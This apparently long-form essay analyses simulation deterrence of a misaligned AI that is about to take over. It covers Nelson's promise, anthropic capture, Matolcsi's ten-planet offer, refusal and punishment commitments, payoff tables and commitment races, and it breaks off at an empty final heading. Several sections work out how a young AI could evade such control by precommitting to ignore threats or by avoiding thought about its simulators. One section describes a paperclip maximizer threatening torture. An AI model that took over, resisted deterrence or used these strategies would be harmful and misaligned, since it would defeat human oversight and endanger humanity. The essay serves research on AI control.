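# Who commits first: simulators who would punish a hostile AI, and a young AI that would ignore them

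## Deterring a hostile AI with simulations, and the first objection

Simulation deterrence is a proposal for protecting humanity from a hostile artificial intelligence that nobody can control. It relies on another civilization whose own AI turned out well and which has since grown powerful. That civilization simulates worlds in which a hostile AI is about to take over, watches how each AI treats the humans around it, and penalizes the ones that do harm. If an AI that takes over a real world thinks there is a fair chance that it is in one of these simulations, it may leave the humans alone to avoid the penalty.

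The subject belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies choices that depend on what others choose. Much of the debate has taken place on mailing lists, blogs and forums. The central problem, familiar from human conflict, is that a threat works only on someone who will respond to it. An AI might commit to ignoring the threat, and the simulators might commit to punishing it anyway.

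A *simulator* is a civilization or AI with enough computing power to run simulations that an AI inside them cannot tell from reality. *Base reality* is the world that is not a simulation run inside another. A *deterrence simulation* is one that a simulator runs to penalize AIs that harm humans, so that AIs in base reality expect the same treatment. Its target is a *young AI*, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its makers wanted) that is just able to take over its world but cannot yet tell whether that world is a simulation. For example, a young AI might be able to outwit every government on Earth but not yet have built the far larger successors that might detect a flaw in the simulation.

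### Nelson's proposal

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. Nelson asked readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. In one, people invent a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, someone accidentally unleashes a rogue AI that same year. Its modest goal is to carry out a certain calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware for C. It is not hostile to people, but they would die as a side effect.

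Nelson also stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds between the two futures. So what can a person in 2007 do to stop the rogue AI from killing everyone? Nelson's answer was to make a promise, loudly, publicly and credibly, with these steps:

1. If the friendly AI arrives, then around 2050, once things have settled down, Nelson asks it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed.
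2. The copy gets the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, so it has no reliable way of knowing that it is a copy.
3. Nelson runs the copy up to the point where it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
4. If the copy goes ahead, Nelson pulls the plug and it never gets its answer to C. If it relents, rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he lets it finish.

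The rogue AI and its copy never exist in the same history, because in the future where the rogue AI is real, the friendly AI never arrived and nobody runs a copy. If the promise works, it is because the rogue AI of 2040 has read the Internet, including the promise, and cannot tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050. Seizing the Earth gets it C if it is the original but loses it C if it is the copy. Sparing the humans lets it finish the calculation either way, though perhaps more slowly or with a little more risk.

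The AI's goal matters a good deal here. Calculating four hundred decimal places is a finite task, and the AI can complete it just as well on a simulator's hardware as on any other. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would be harder to satisfy.

Nelson gave the plan a "low (but non-zero!) probability" of success, as quoted in Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), and thought the result probably depended on what the AI believed about probability itself. Turchin calls this the most explicit proposal of its kind and sees the AI's trust as its weak point. The AI may doubt that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI in 2050, that a friendly AI could model the rogue AI, or that anyone would ever have built a friendly AI.

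A second version of the promise left the details to the friendly AI. Nelson would ask it which promise, of all those a person could have made in 2007, would have worked best on a rogue AI, and would then act as though that had been the promise all along. Nelson later developed this into an "Open Promise" with explicit limits. Keeping it should use no more than about one part in 100,000 of what humanity owns after superintelligence arrives, and should not require anything that people of that time consider blatantly unethical. Publicly committing to it should also raise humanity's prospects by at least one part in 100,000. Cutting the chance of extinction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would be enough to qualify. The thresholds are this low because simulators with the resources of many stars would give up little by keeping the promise, even if it seldom worked.

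Nelson soon found that the philosopher Adam Elga had already made a similar argument. Elga's 2004 paper is about a Dr. Evil who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) guessed that Elga would not give in if put in Dr. Evil's place. In an introduction to the AI version for lay readers, Nelson conceded that neither author nor reader would ever accept such an argument, and hoped only that some AIs might.

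### Why the humans seemed to move first

The phrase "first-mover" advantage comes from a draft that Nelson posted on the same blog in October 2007, which explains it with an example. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would mistakenly build a version of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Nobody else can tell which of them is competent, and a coin toss decides who gets to build.

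Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build Bob's AI inside a simulation, feed it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it treats people decently. Nelson assigned Bob's AI a value of 1 for taking over the world with no regard for anyone, 0.999 for taking over while leaving people reasonable autonomy, and 0 for being shut off.

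Bob's AI starts with the same inputs whoever wins the toss, so it behaves the same way in both cases. It gets 0.999 for certain if it behaves decently, whereas ruthless behaviour gets it 1 if Bob won and nothing if Alice won. It should therefore behave decently if it thinks the chance that it is in Alice's simulation is more than one in a thousand.

The AI in this story can predict people better than they can predict each other, and Nelson assumes that it effectively takes over their minds once they start reading its output. Their only advantage is that they exist before it does, so Alice can announce her terms before the AI can set any of its own. Nelson added that the AI must be able to foresee that Alice and her friendly AI will really do what she said, a requirement that "may be hard for Alice".

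Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (December 2007) lists six ways the plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it with the axiom that its world is real. The last entry includes an AI with a built-in "anti-social" goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, by reward or by punishment, even when giving way would serve its other goals. In the comments, Michael Vassar raised the opposite worry, that humans might be unable to commit themselves to running the simulations once they had their friendly AI and the danger was over.

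### Anthropic capture, and ten planets

*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, brought the idea to a wider readership. Bostrom, a philosopher known for the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, calls it *anthropic capture*. The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as a control method in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

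Bostrom argues that an early AI, which uses only a small fraction of one planet's resources, would take far less computing power to simulate than a mature superintelligence spread across galaxies. A mature civilization could run enormous numbers of early AIs on a minute share of its computers. If even a modest fraction of mature civilizations choose to, an early AI should take seriously the possibility that it is simulated. This doubt doesn't depend on anyone having promised anything in 2007, but without a promise, or something like one, the AI has less idea what the simulators want from it.

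According to Bostrom, the effect on an AI's behaviour depends on what it values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and considers twice as many twice as good, may reason that it can make vastly more of them in base reality than in a simulation. It may therefore act as if its world were real even while thinking that it is probably in a simulation. This reasoning does not apply to Nelson's AI with its 400 decimal places.

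Matolcsi's scheme is meant to win over the paperclip maximizer too, by rewarding it. A successful humanity simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, well enough to fool a young AI, and waits for a misaligned AI to take over one of them. To earn ten planets in the simulators' own universe, that AI must stabilize its world and prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, but otherwise do the humans no harm. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has bound itself, can expect at best a server to run on.

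The paperclip maximizer loses one planet by sparing the humans if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Counting planets alone, it should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven. Matolcsi treats ten as a made-up figure, and says the simulators can adjust both it and the number of simulations if humanity's chance of success turns out to have been low.

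Matolcsi accepts that this is basically what others call acausal trade. *Acausal* describes influence through prediction or simulation, with no signal passing between the parties. Suppose two copies of one program are sealed in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate. They influence each other acausally because each can expect the other to make the same choice. In Matolcsi's scheme, the parties are a humanity that succeeded and an AI that defeated a different humanity. Each gives something up in its own world because it expects the other to do the same.

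### The objection of May 2010

In May 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued that Nelson's deterrence does not work. The commenter drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a party to a conflict can gain by making itself unable to receive threats.

Suppose the rogue AI starts up with its goal and its powers of reasoning, but has not yet looked at the outside world. It can already work out that someone may try to threaten it with simulations, and that such threats are worth making only against an AI that might give in. It therefore modifies itself, before looking outside, so that it cannot understand such threats. When it later comes across Nelson's promise, the promise has no effect on it.

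In the other future, Nelson has a friendly AI and asks it for a faithful copy of the rogue one. The copy starts from the same code and goes through the same early steps, so it too stops understanding threats before the simulators can threaten it. Shutting it down would achieve nothing, because the original made the same change without having heard of the simulators. Simulators who care only about results would not bother, and the original can rely on that. Nelson's humans moved first in time, but in their own simulation the AI has already moved. Which move counts as first is a question of *logical order*, the order in which decisions depend on one another through prediction, which can differ from their order in time.

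The AI makes a *commitment*, which is a change to itself or its situation that fixes how it will act later, even if it would then prefer to act otherwise. A general who burns the bridge behind his army makes a commitment, because his soldiers cannot retreat when the battle goes badly. The AI commits to act as if no simulator had threatened it, which is called a *refusal commitment*.

Nelson's list of failures already allowed for an AI that would not let itself be manipulated, but only as a quirk that some AIs might happen to have. The LessWrong commenter gave a reason why any rogue AI would want to acquire it. That is a much more serious problem, because the proposal can still work if a few AIs resist manipulation, but not if every competent one chooses to. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) comes closer to the commenter's objection, with an entry for an AI that regards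 this kind of deterrence as "coercion" and ignores it, or retaliates, as a matter of policy.

The commenter was not sure of the argument, and on repeating it in a later discussion admitted to having no idea whether it was correct. A reply in the original thread agreed that deterrence must fail, but only on two assumptions:

- All AIs modify themselves to ignore threats from all agents, including agents they consider irrational.
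- Any deterrence simulation counts as a threat.

The reply asked what reason there was to believe either of these, and whether the objector had a concrete definition of "threat" in mind.

It was a good reply. The argument shows at most that a rogue AI has an incentive to make itself ignore threats, and an AI may miss the opportunity or bungle it. Nelson never claimed more than a small chance of success, so a method that deterred one rogue AI in ten would have exceeded the original hopes. The point about irrational agents matters even more. Ignoring threats is safe against a simulator who drops any threat that will not work, but if the simulator is stubborn enough to punish regardless, the AI loses everything it might have had in every simulation. Deterrence simulations also may not all be threats. Matolcsi denies that an offer of ten planets is one, and an AI that has made itself ignore threats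 might still be able to consider an offer.

When the objection came up again on LessWrong, another commenter argued that the simulators could resolve to carry out the threat whether or not they expect the AI to have modified itself. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to modify itself. Such a resolution, if it holds, is a *punishment commitment*, meaning that the simulators bind themselves to run deterrence simulations and to punish whatever policy the AI turns out to have if that policy harms humans.

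Both sides can now use the same trick, so they are in a *commitment race*, in which each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Two drivers speeding towards each other on a narrow road are in such a race if each can win by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. If both throw it out, they crash. The equivalent here is a *standoff*, in which the AI refuses and the simulators punish it, as each had committed to do.

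Some agents would not need to rewrite themselves. An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. An updateless gambler who would have agreed to a bet before the coin was tossed pays after losing, even if nobody can force him to. An updateless AI could read Nelson's promise and still ignore it, because ignoring such promises looked like the best policy beforehand. Updateless simulators could likewise punish that AI because punishing it looked like the best policy beforehand, even after doing so had stopped being useful to them.

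So the simulators want the AI to reason about a world in which they have already committed to punish, and the AI wants the simulators to find that it has already committed to refuse. They cannot both succeed, which raises the question of which side, if either, can commit first.

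## What each side gains by committing

How much each side should want to commit first depends on what it would gain by committing and what it would lose in a standoff. A small game makes these easier to compare. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a young AI would lose by sparing humanity or how much a distant civilization would value that outcome.

### The game

The young AI and the simulators each choose between a *responsive policy* and a commitment. A player with a responsive policy does whatever is best given what it finds the other side doing or expects it to do. A responsive AI spares humanity if it expects punishment otherwise, and responsive simulators run deterrence simulations only if these would work on the AI in question. A refusing AI has made the refusal commitment, and bound simulators have made the punishment commitment.

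Four numbers determine the payoffs:

- Sparing humanity costs the AI 1.
- Punishment costs the AI 5. This already allows for the AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation. For example, a shutdown that would cost it 50 counts as 5 if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is one in ten.
- The simulators gain 10 if the AI spares humanity.
- The simulators pay 1 to run the simulations.

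Each cell of the table gives the AI's payoff and then the simulators'.

| | Responsive simulators | Bound simulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive AI** | −1, 9 | −1, 9 |
| **Refusing AI** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |

The two sides' payoffs are on separate scales, so the AI's loss of 5 can't be compared in size with the simulators' gain of 10.

If the AI is responsive, the simulators' policy makes no difference to the outcome. Responsive simulators go ahead because they see that deterrence would work on this AI, and bound simulators go ahead regardless. The AI expects punishment in both cases and spares humanity, which leaves the simulators with 10 minus the 1 they spent. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this behaviour in *The Commitment Races problem*. He calls agents that look only at the consequences of their actions "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and also "cowards",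 because they give in to credible threats themselves.

An AI that commits to refusing because responsive simulators would then leave it alone counts as a refusing AI in the table, and both sides get 0. Zero is only the baseline for the payoffs. The humans in the AI's world still die, as they would have if nobody had thought of deterrence simulations.

The remaining outcome is the standoff, in which the AI loses 5 and the simulators lose the 1 they spent.

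### Two equilibria, and the game of Chicken

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. This game has one equilibrium that the AI prefers and another that the simulators prefer.

The AI prefers the outcome in which it refuses and the simulators are responsive. Both sides then get 0. The AI would get −1 if it became responsive, and the simulators would get −1 if they bound themselves. The simulators prefer the outcome in which they are bound and the AI is responsive. They then get 9, which they cannot improve on, and the AI gets −1 but would get −5 by refusing.

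The other two outcomes are unstable. If both sides are responsive, the AI would rather refuse. In a standoff, each side would be better off if it could back down while the other held firm.

The standoff between the simulators and the AI has the same general shape as Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1, the driver who goes straight gains 1, and each loses 1,000 if they crash. One driver swerving while the other goes straight is an equilibrium, and each driver wants the other to swerve. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) notes that Chicken and games about threats generally have one such equilibrium in favour of each player. They also generally have an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, which is worse for both.

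The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) illustrates this in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* with two people who can each claim a nearby asset or defer to the other. A lone claimant gets 99, and if both claim it they fight and lose 1 each. Myerson interprets ownership as a shared expectation about who will claim and who will defer. Once everyone expects a certain person to claim the asset, the other does best to defer, even though the payoffs would support the opposite arrangement equally well. Two neighbours can get such an expectation from custom or from the asset's history. A young AI and a civilization it has never encountered have much less to go on, so each is more tempted to try to settle the matter by committing.

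In Chicken, a driver who is sure that the other will swerve gains by going straight. In the deterrence game, however, the simulators gain nothing by binding themselves against an AI that is sure to be responsive, because they get 9 either way, and they lose 1 by binding themselves against an AI that is sure to refuse. A punishment commitment can therefore benefit them only if it changes what the AI does. The AI's position is more like the driver's, because it gains 1 by refusing if it knows that the simulators are responsive.

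### Winning by giving up options

A person can gain by having fewer choices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic explanation, describing how a buyer could get a house worth $20,000 to him for only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then shows the bet to the seller. Paying $19,000 would now cost the buyer $24,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

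Committing works equally well for the seller, if the seller does it first. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone can make an offer absolutely binding by adding "cross my heart". Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other party can only accept or reject it. But if the two bargain by post, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. If so, their demands are incompatible and there is no sale, although both would have preferred almost any price in between. A standoff between an AI committed to refusing and simulators committed to punishing it has the same structure.

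The buyer of the house only had to commit to his own price, but someone who wants to deter an action with a threat must commit to a response that depends on what the other party does. Simulators who shut down every AI in their simulations, whether or not it spared the humans, would give no AI a reason to spare anyone.

*The Blackmail Equation* (2010), Stuart Armstrong's account of a model by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, works through this point with a baron and a countess who have had an affair. The baron wants hush money. Payment would transfer 10 from her to him, and exposure would cost each of them 100. He has four possible tactics:

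- keep quiet whatever she does;
- tell whatever she does;
- tell only if she pays;
- tell only if she does not pay.

The baron considers what the countess would do if she took each tactic as settled. She would pay only in the last case, so he chooses that tactic and collects 10. He never has to expose the affair, so it hardly matters to him how much exposure would have hurt.

In the model, the countess treats the baron's tactic as a fact she cannot influence. An early commenter asked what would stop her from having already committed never to respond to blackmail, and another answered that whoever commits first wins. The responsive AI in the table is in the countess's position, and it can escape that position by committing to refuse.

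Schelling argued that the victim's best defence is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat, and the next best is to commit to it. Threatening someone who is already committed cannot deter them, and only ensures that both sides are harmed. The victim can also be, or pretend to be, too obstinate or too ignorant to respond to threats. But the victim has to do this before the other party commits, because once a committed threat is on its way, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

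The threatener has a difficulty too, because carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves the threatener worse off and achieves nothing. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. The simulators' commitment to punish is of the first kind. Their task is easier than the baron's, because they only have to persuade the AI that they would waste 1, while he has to persuade the countess that he would lose 100 out of spite.

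### When refusal pays the AI

Suppose the AI does not know which kind of simulators it faces. Let *q* be the chance that they punish even if the AI has committed to refuse. A responsive AI loses 1 with either kind. A refusing AI loses nothing if the simulators are responsive and 5 if they are bound, so it loses 5*q* on average. Refusing is therefore better if *q* is below 1/5.

For instance, suppose the AI would lose 1 by sparing humanity and 5 by being punished. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulators are bound to punish it for refusing, it would lose 0.5 on average by refusing, so it should refuse. At 30%, it would lose 1.5 on average, so it should give in. In general, the AI should give in when this probability is higher than the loss from sparing humanity divided by the loss from punishment.

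Nuclear strategists were familiar with this kind of calculation. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) considered whether the Soviet Union would launch a surprise attack on the United States. The more likely the Soviets thought an American attack was, the more attractive it would be to strike first. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of an American attack at which they would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It depends only on how good or bad each outcome would be for the Soviets, not on how likely they think an American attack is. American policy could affect either the critical risk or the Soviets' estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

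The simulators also have two ways to make refusal less attractive. They can lower the AI's threshold by making the punishment worse or by running more simulations, which makes the AI think it is more likely to be in one. Doubling the AI's loss from punishment to 10 halves the threshold to 1/10. They can also raise *q* by making their threat to punish refusal more believable. These methods can conflict, because, as Schelling remarks, no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it unbelievable. If the AI is sure the simulators would not carry out the punishment, making it more severe will not change the AI's choice.

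Nelson's example of Alice and Bob gives a much lower threshold than 1/5. Bob's AI loses 0.001 by treating people decently and 1 if it is shut down. If it thinks it is equally likely to be in Alice's simulation or in base reality, the weighted loss from a shutdown is 0.5. The threshold is 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 1/500, so Bob's AI should refuse to treat people decently only if it is more than 99.8% sure that Alice would not punish an AI that refuses.

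This is a serious problem for the argument that every competent AI would choose to ignore threats. If an AI gives up as little by sparing humanity as Nelson supposed, it needs to be extremely confident that the simulators won't punish it before refusal is worth the risk. It might be confident because punishing an AI that refuses is pointless. But it would have to be nearly certain that no simulators are stubborn, and that none have committed to punishing because they expect AIs to reason this way. An AI that wants the whole universe for itself and suffers little from a shutdown in a simulation would give in only at a higher probability of punishment. If it would lose more by sparing humanity than from the weighted punishment, that threshold is above 1, and no threat of that size could deter it.

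### When a punishment commitment pays the simulators

The simulators may not know what kind of AI they will face either. Let *p* be the share of young AIs that yield if the simulators are responsive, and *p′* the share that yield if the simulators are bound.

Responsive simulators get 9 from each AI that yields and leave the rest alone, so they average 9*p*. Bound simulators get 9 from each AI that yields but waste 1 on each AI that refuses, so they average 9*p′* − (1 − *p′*). Binding themselves is the better policy if

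9(*p′* − *p*) > 1 − *p′*.

The left side is what the simulators gain from the additional AIs that yield, and the right side is what they spend punishing the ones that still refuse.

Suppose 40% of young AIs would yield to responsive simulators, who therefore average 3.6. If committing to punish raises the share to 50%, the simulators get 4.5 from the AIs that yield and lose 0.5 punishing the others. They end up with 4.0, so they do better by committing. If the commitment raises the share only to 45%, they end up with 3.5 and would have done better to stay responsive. If it changes no AI's policy, they end up with 3.0, because they lose 0.6 punishing AIs that would have refused anyway.

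The condition is easier to remember in another form. Rearranging it gives

(*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) > 1/10.

So the commitment must win over more than a tenth of the AIs that would otherwise have refused, however many that is. The tenth is the resources used to run the simulations divided by the gain from a spared humanity. Even if every AI would refuse responsive simulators, as the LessWrong commenter feared, the commitment would need to win over only slightly more than one AI in ten.

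The baron needs much better odds. If the countess would never pay without a binding threat, he gains 10 when his threat works and loses 100 when it fails. He should therefore commit only if he thinks the chance that she will pay is above 10/11, or about 91%. The simulators can accept worse odds because their simulations take few resources compared with what they hope to gain. Nelson's limit on spending could lower the odds they need even further. If they spend one part in 100,000 of what they own and value another humanity's survival as highly as all of it, they need to win over only slightly more than one refusing AI in 100,000.

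Even at low cost, a punishment commitment helps the simulators only if it changes some AI's policy. It can do that only when the AI's policy still depends on what it expects the simulators to do. An AI with the payoffs in the table will yield if the commitment raises its estimate of *q* from below 1/5 to above it. The commitment won't sway an AI that fixed its policy without considering the simulators, or one that never predicts the commitment. If all young AIs are of these two kinds, *p′* equals *p* and the commitment isn't worth paying for.

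### What the game leaves out

The simulators seem well placed to make a successful threat, judging by three rules of thumb in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay about when threats are feasible. The threatener should have much to gain and little to lose, the victim should have little to gain from resisting compared with what it might lose, and the threat should hurt the victim much more than the threatener. In this game, the simulators stand to gain 9 or lose 1. By refusing, the AI stands to gain 1 or lose 4 compared with giving in. In a standoff, the AI loses 5 and the simulators lose 1. But these payoffs are assumptions of the game, and they don't show whether the AI has already committed.

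It is also a single encounter between two parties. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in once may invite more threats, so a party that gives in can lose much more than the first demand. If many civilizations run deterrence simulations and make different demands, a young AI that yields to one may have to yield to others, and sparing humanity could be only one of the demands it has to meet. Threats are also pointless in a population where nobody ever gives in. If young AIs can predict one another, each may have a further reason to refuse, because the others would then refuse too.

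The deterrence game also leaves out retaliation. In another of the essay's examples, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of hers and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to respond, pressing Alice's button costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Making the standoff worse for both sides would add retaliation to the game. It is less clear how a young AI could retaliate against simulators it cannot reach, although if its world is real, it might later destroy things they value.

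An AI's chance of being in a simulation should depend partly on its own policy and on the simulators', because bound simulators create simulated copies of refusing AIs, whereas responsive simulators have no use for copies once they learn that the AI would refuse. But the game includes that chance in a fixed punishment of 5. The game also lets responsive simulators learn the AI's policy without lowering their payoff, whereas simulating the other player lowers a player's payoff in the games that Kovařík and colleagues study. The simulator in those games always does whatever is best once it knows the other player's move, so the results apply to responsive simulators but not to bound ones.

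The game also leaves out rewards for good behaviour and AIs that refuse only some of the time. It assumes that either side can bind itself without loss, mistakes or second thoughts. Each side would like its commitment in place before the other decides, but "before" refers to logical order, because the game does not model time.

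## What it means to commit first when one side can simulate the other

In ordinary bargaining, the side that commits earlier usually wins, because the other side hears about the commitment before making its own. But if one side can use simulation to work out what the other will do, a decision made in 2007 may depend on one that nobody will make until 2040. "First" can then mean at least three things.

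### Time, learning and dependence

The simplest meaning of committing first is committing earlier in time. In Nelson's story, humans make the promise in 2007, the rogue AI appears in 2040 and its copy in 2050, so the humans are 33 years ahead of the AI.

Commitments can also be ordered by when each party learns about the other. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* uses this order and warns that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own subjective timeline, and an agent that looks only at consequences gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An AI built in 2040 can therefore be ahead of a promise made in 2007 if it settles its policy before reading the promise.

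Logical order is about which decision depends on which. Suppose a café owner prints the week's menu on Monday and leaves fish off it for Friday, because the rival across the street always cooks fish on Fridays. The menu depends on the rival's cooking through the owner's prediction, but the rival never looks at the menu, so the dependence runs only one way. The rival's decision is therefore logically first, even though the rival cooks four days after the menu is printed.

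A rogue AI that commits to refusing before it looks at the outside world is in the rival's position. Its copy refuses in 2050, more than forty years after Nelson's promise. But the refusal doesn't depend on the promise, while responsive simulators decide whether to punish based on the refusal. If the AI had read the promise and taken it into account before settling its policy, the humans could have been first in logical order as well as in time.

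Sometimes neither side commits first. Nelson wrote the promise with some idea of how a rogue AI would reason, and the AI may read it with some idea of how Nelson's descendants would reason. If each decision depends on a prediction of the other, the predictions can become circular. The logical order is clear only when one decision depends on the other but not vice versa.

### Why the AI seems to be first

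The case for the AI rests on a difference in computing power, and oddly it favours the side with less:

1. The simulators can run the AI in full, so they can see its policy.
2. Once they have seen it, they do whatever is best for them given that policy.
3. The AI cannot run the simulators. All it has is a general expectation about what simulators are like.
4. A punishment commitment can therefore influence the AI only through that expectation.

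If all this is right, the simulators would naturally respond to the AI's commitment rather than commit first. An AI that commits to refusing can count on them to notice and leave it alone, while simulators who commit to punishing cannot show the AI that they have done so.

However, the simulators must have the AI before they can run it. Nelson's friendly AI has to reconstruct a rogue AI that never existed in its own history. In an argument about Matolcsi's scheme, one critic objected that civilizations could build an astronomical number of different AIs. Distant simulators, the critic argued, can only sample from a rough guess at which AIs exist, so they would almost never simulate the one that took over a particular planet. The reply was that they don't need to, because the simulated AI can be quite unlike the real one as long as neither can tell which of them it is.

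That reply may preserve the deterrence, but it also weakens the AI's claim to have committed first. If the simulators never see this particular AI, its refusal can't influence them. They see other AIs that more or less resemble it, and it benefits only if those AIs refuse too. Simulators who find that deterrence works on most of their sample may well keep punishing the exceptions, especially if they can't tell in advance which AIs those will be. Both sides would then be relying on a general expectation about the other, and the AI's advantage would be much smaller than it first appeared.

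### Simulators who refuse to look

Simulators who have committed to punishing refusal can see that an AI would refuse and still punish it. But they have to commit before they look, because a commitment made in response to a refusal comes too late to prevent it.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that this kind of deliberate ignorance can defeat a commitment, because a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In Chicken, a driver can throw out the steering wheel to make the other swerve, but the other can counter this by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter added that if each driver also had a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves, they would be back in the original game, but still with no reason to throw out their wheels.

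Kokotajlo answered that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold, and that the drivers may still crash if each guesses wrongly about the other's equipment. The reader countered that going without the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it. The reader also thought that parties who interact through simulation can avoid the problem, because either can end the interaction by declining to simulate the other.

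Kokotajlo disagreed, because Bob can still simulate Alice even if she does not simulate him. He would see that she will act on her prior beliefs whatever he does, so he may as well adapt to her. Choosing not to simulate him is therefore a kind of commitment.

If the simulators avoid looking at what the AI would do, the AI could still base its choice on what they would do. But it can barely do this, because it can't simulate them to check whether they have looked. The simulators also can't avoid looking forever, because they have to run the AI to punish it. The most they can do is bind themselves before starting the first simulation.

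*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post, recommends committing before simulating anyone. It opens with a story about people who simulate first. In 2050, a flourishing humanity asks its friendly superintelligence to simulate other ways history could have gone. In half of the simulations, a paperclip maximizer takes over. It knows that some civilizations will simulate it, and threatens to simulate them in return one day and torture them if they have not made enough paperclips. Shutting down the simulation would not help, because a similar AI exists elsewhere. The humans inspect its code, find that it would carry out the threat, and give in. They lose despite having more computing power because they ran the simulation before deciding how they would respond to threats.

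According to the post, neither side needs to hurry to commit. Each must commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it chooses when to read it. Each must also commit before its deliberations use so much computing power that nobody else could simulate them, but that deadline isn't pressing either.

Within days the author had added two doubts. One was whether a party can work out what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side well enough to be influenced by it. Simulators descended from us would find it hard to avoid this, because the argument that a young AI would refuse has been public since 2010, and anyone who has followed it has already simulated the AI very crudely in their head.

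The other doubt was about exceptions. Suppose the simulators resolve never to yield to a committed AI, unless it committed before realizing that anyone would make this exception. The exception lets an AI win by committing blindly, which restarts the race to commit first, even though it seems harmless because no AI can have committed in order to exploit it. I think this is the more serious problem, because better self-control would not solve it.

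### What the AI can know about the simulators

The AI cannot simulate the simulators, but it can reason about them, and even a young superintelligence might do that rather well. It might conclude that civilizations that survive their own AIs probably understand commitment, and that punishing would take few of their resources, so some of them will have committed to it. With the payoffs used earlier, the AI should give in if it thinks the chance of being punished for refusing is above one in five.

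No single civilization can change the AI's estimate much, even if it goes to great lengths to bind itself. Its commitment matters only if it is correlated with the choices of many other civilizations that reason the same way. If they all reason alike, an AI that retraces their reasoning can predict them all at once. The AI's policy then depends on theirs, so the commitment to punish comes first logically, even though the AI has never seen a simulator.

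So thinking about simulators is risky for the AI. In the comments on his post, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent in this position could make a cautious early change to itself, so that it keeps learning but puts off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found good ways of bargaining. This is the AI's version of the blindfold. The AI must know enough about simulators to want this change, but not so much that they have already influenced it, which may be difficult for an AI trained on a large part of the Internet.

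Economists have found that a commitment can lose its value when the other side cannot see it clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the first-mover advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013) reached a similar conclusion for many standard games in which the second mover must pay a small cost to look. Roughly, a second mover who is sure what the first mover has done will not pay to check. The first mover could then do something else unnoticed, and once the second mover realizes this, it can no longer be sure what the first mover has done.

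This reasoning hurts the simulators more than the AI when applied to deterrence. Suppose the AI spares humanity because it expects punishment otherwise. Simulators who are confident of this could save resources by not running any simulations, since the AI would never find out. An AI that works this out will stop expecting punishment. This problem doesn't appear in the payoff table in the previous section because the table is based on the assumption that the AI's expectations about the simulators are correct.

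Refusal does not break down in the same way. If the simulators expect AIs to refuse, they run no deterrence simulations, so an AI would gain nothing by secretly abandoning its refusal. The AI's preferred outcome can therefore survive without either side observing the other, while the simulators' preferred outcome needs an AI that predicts them accurately enough to notice if they stop running the simulations.

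In the other half of Morgan and Vardy's result, commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. This gives the simulators some hope, because a real young AI might be deterred by a threat that an ideal reasoner would see through.

### Should the weaker player win?

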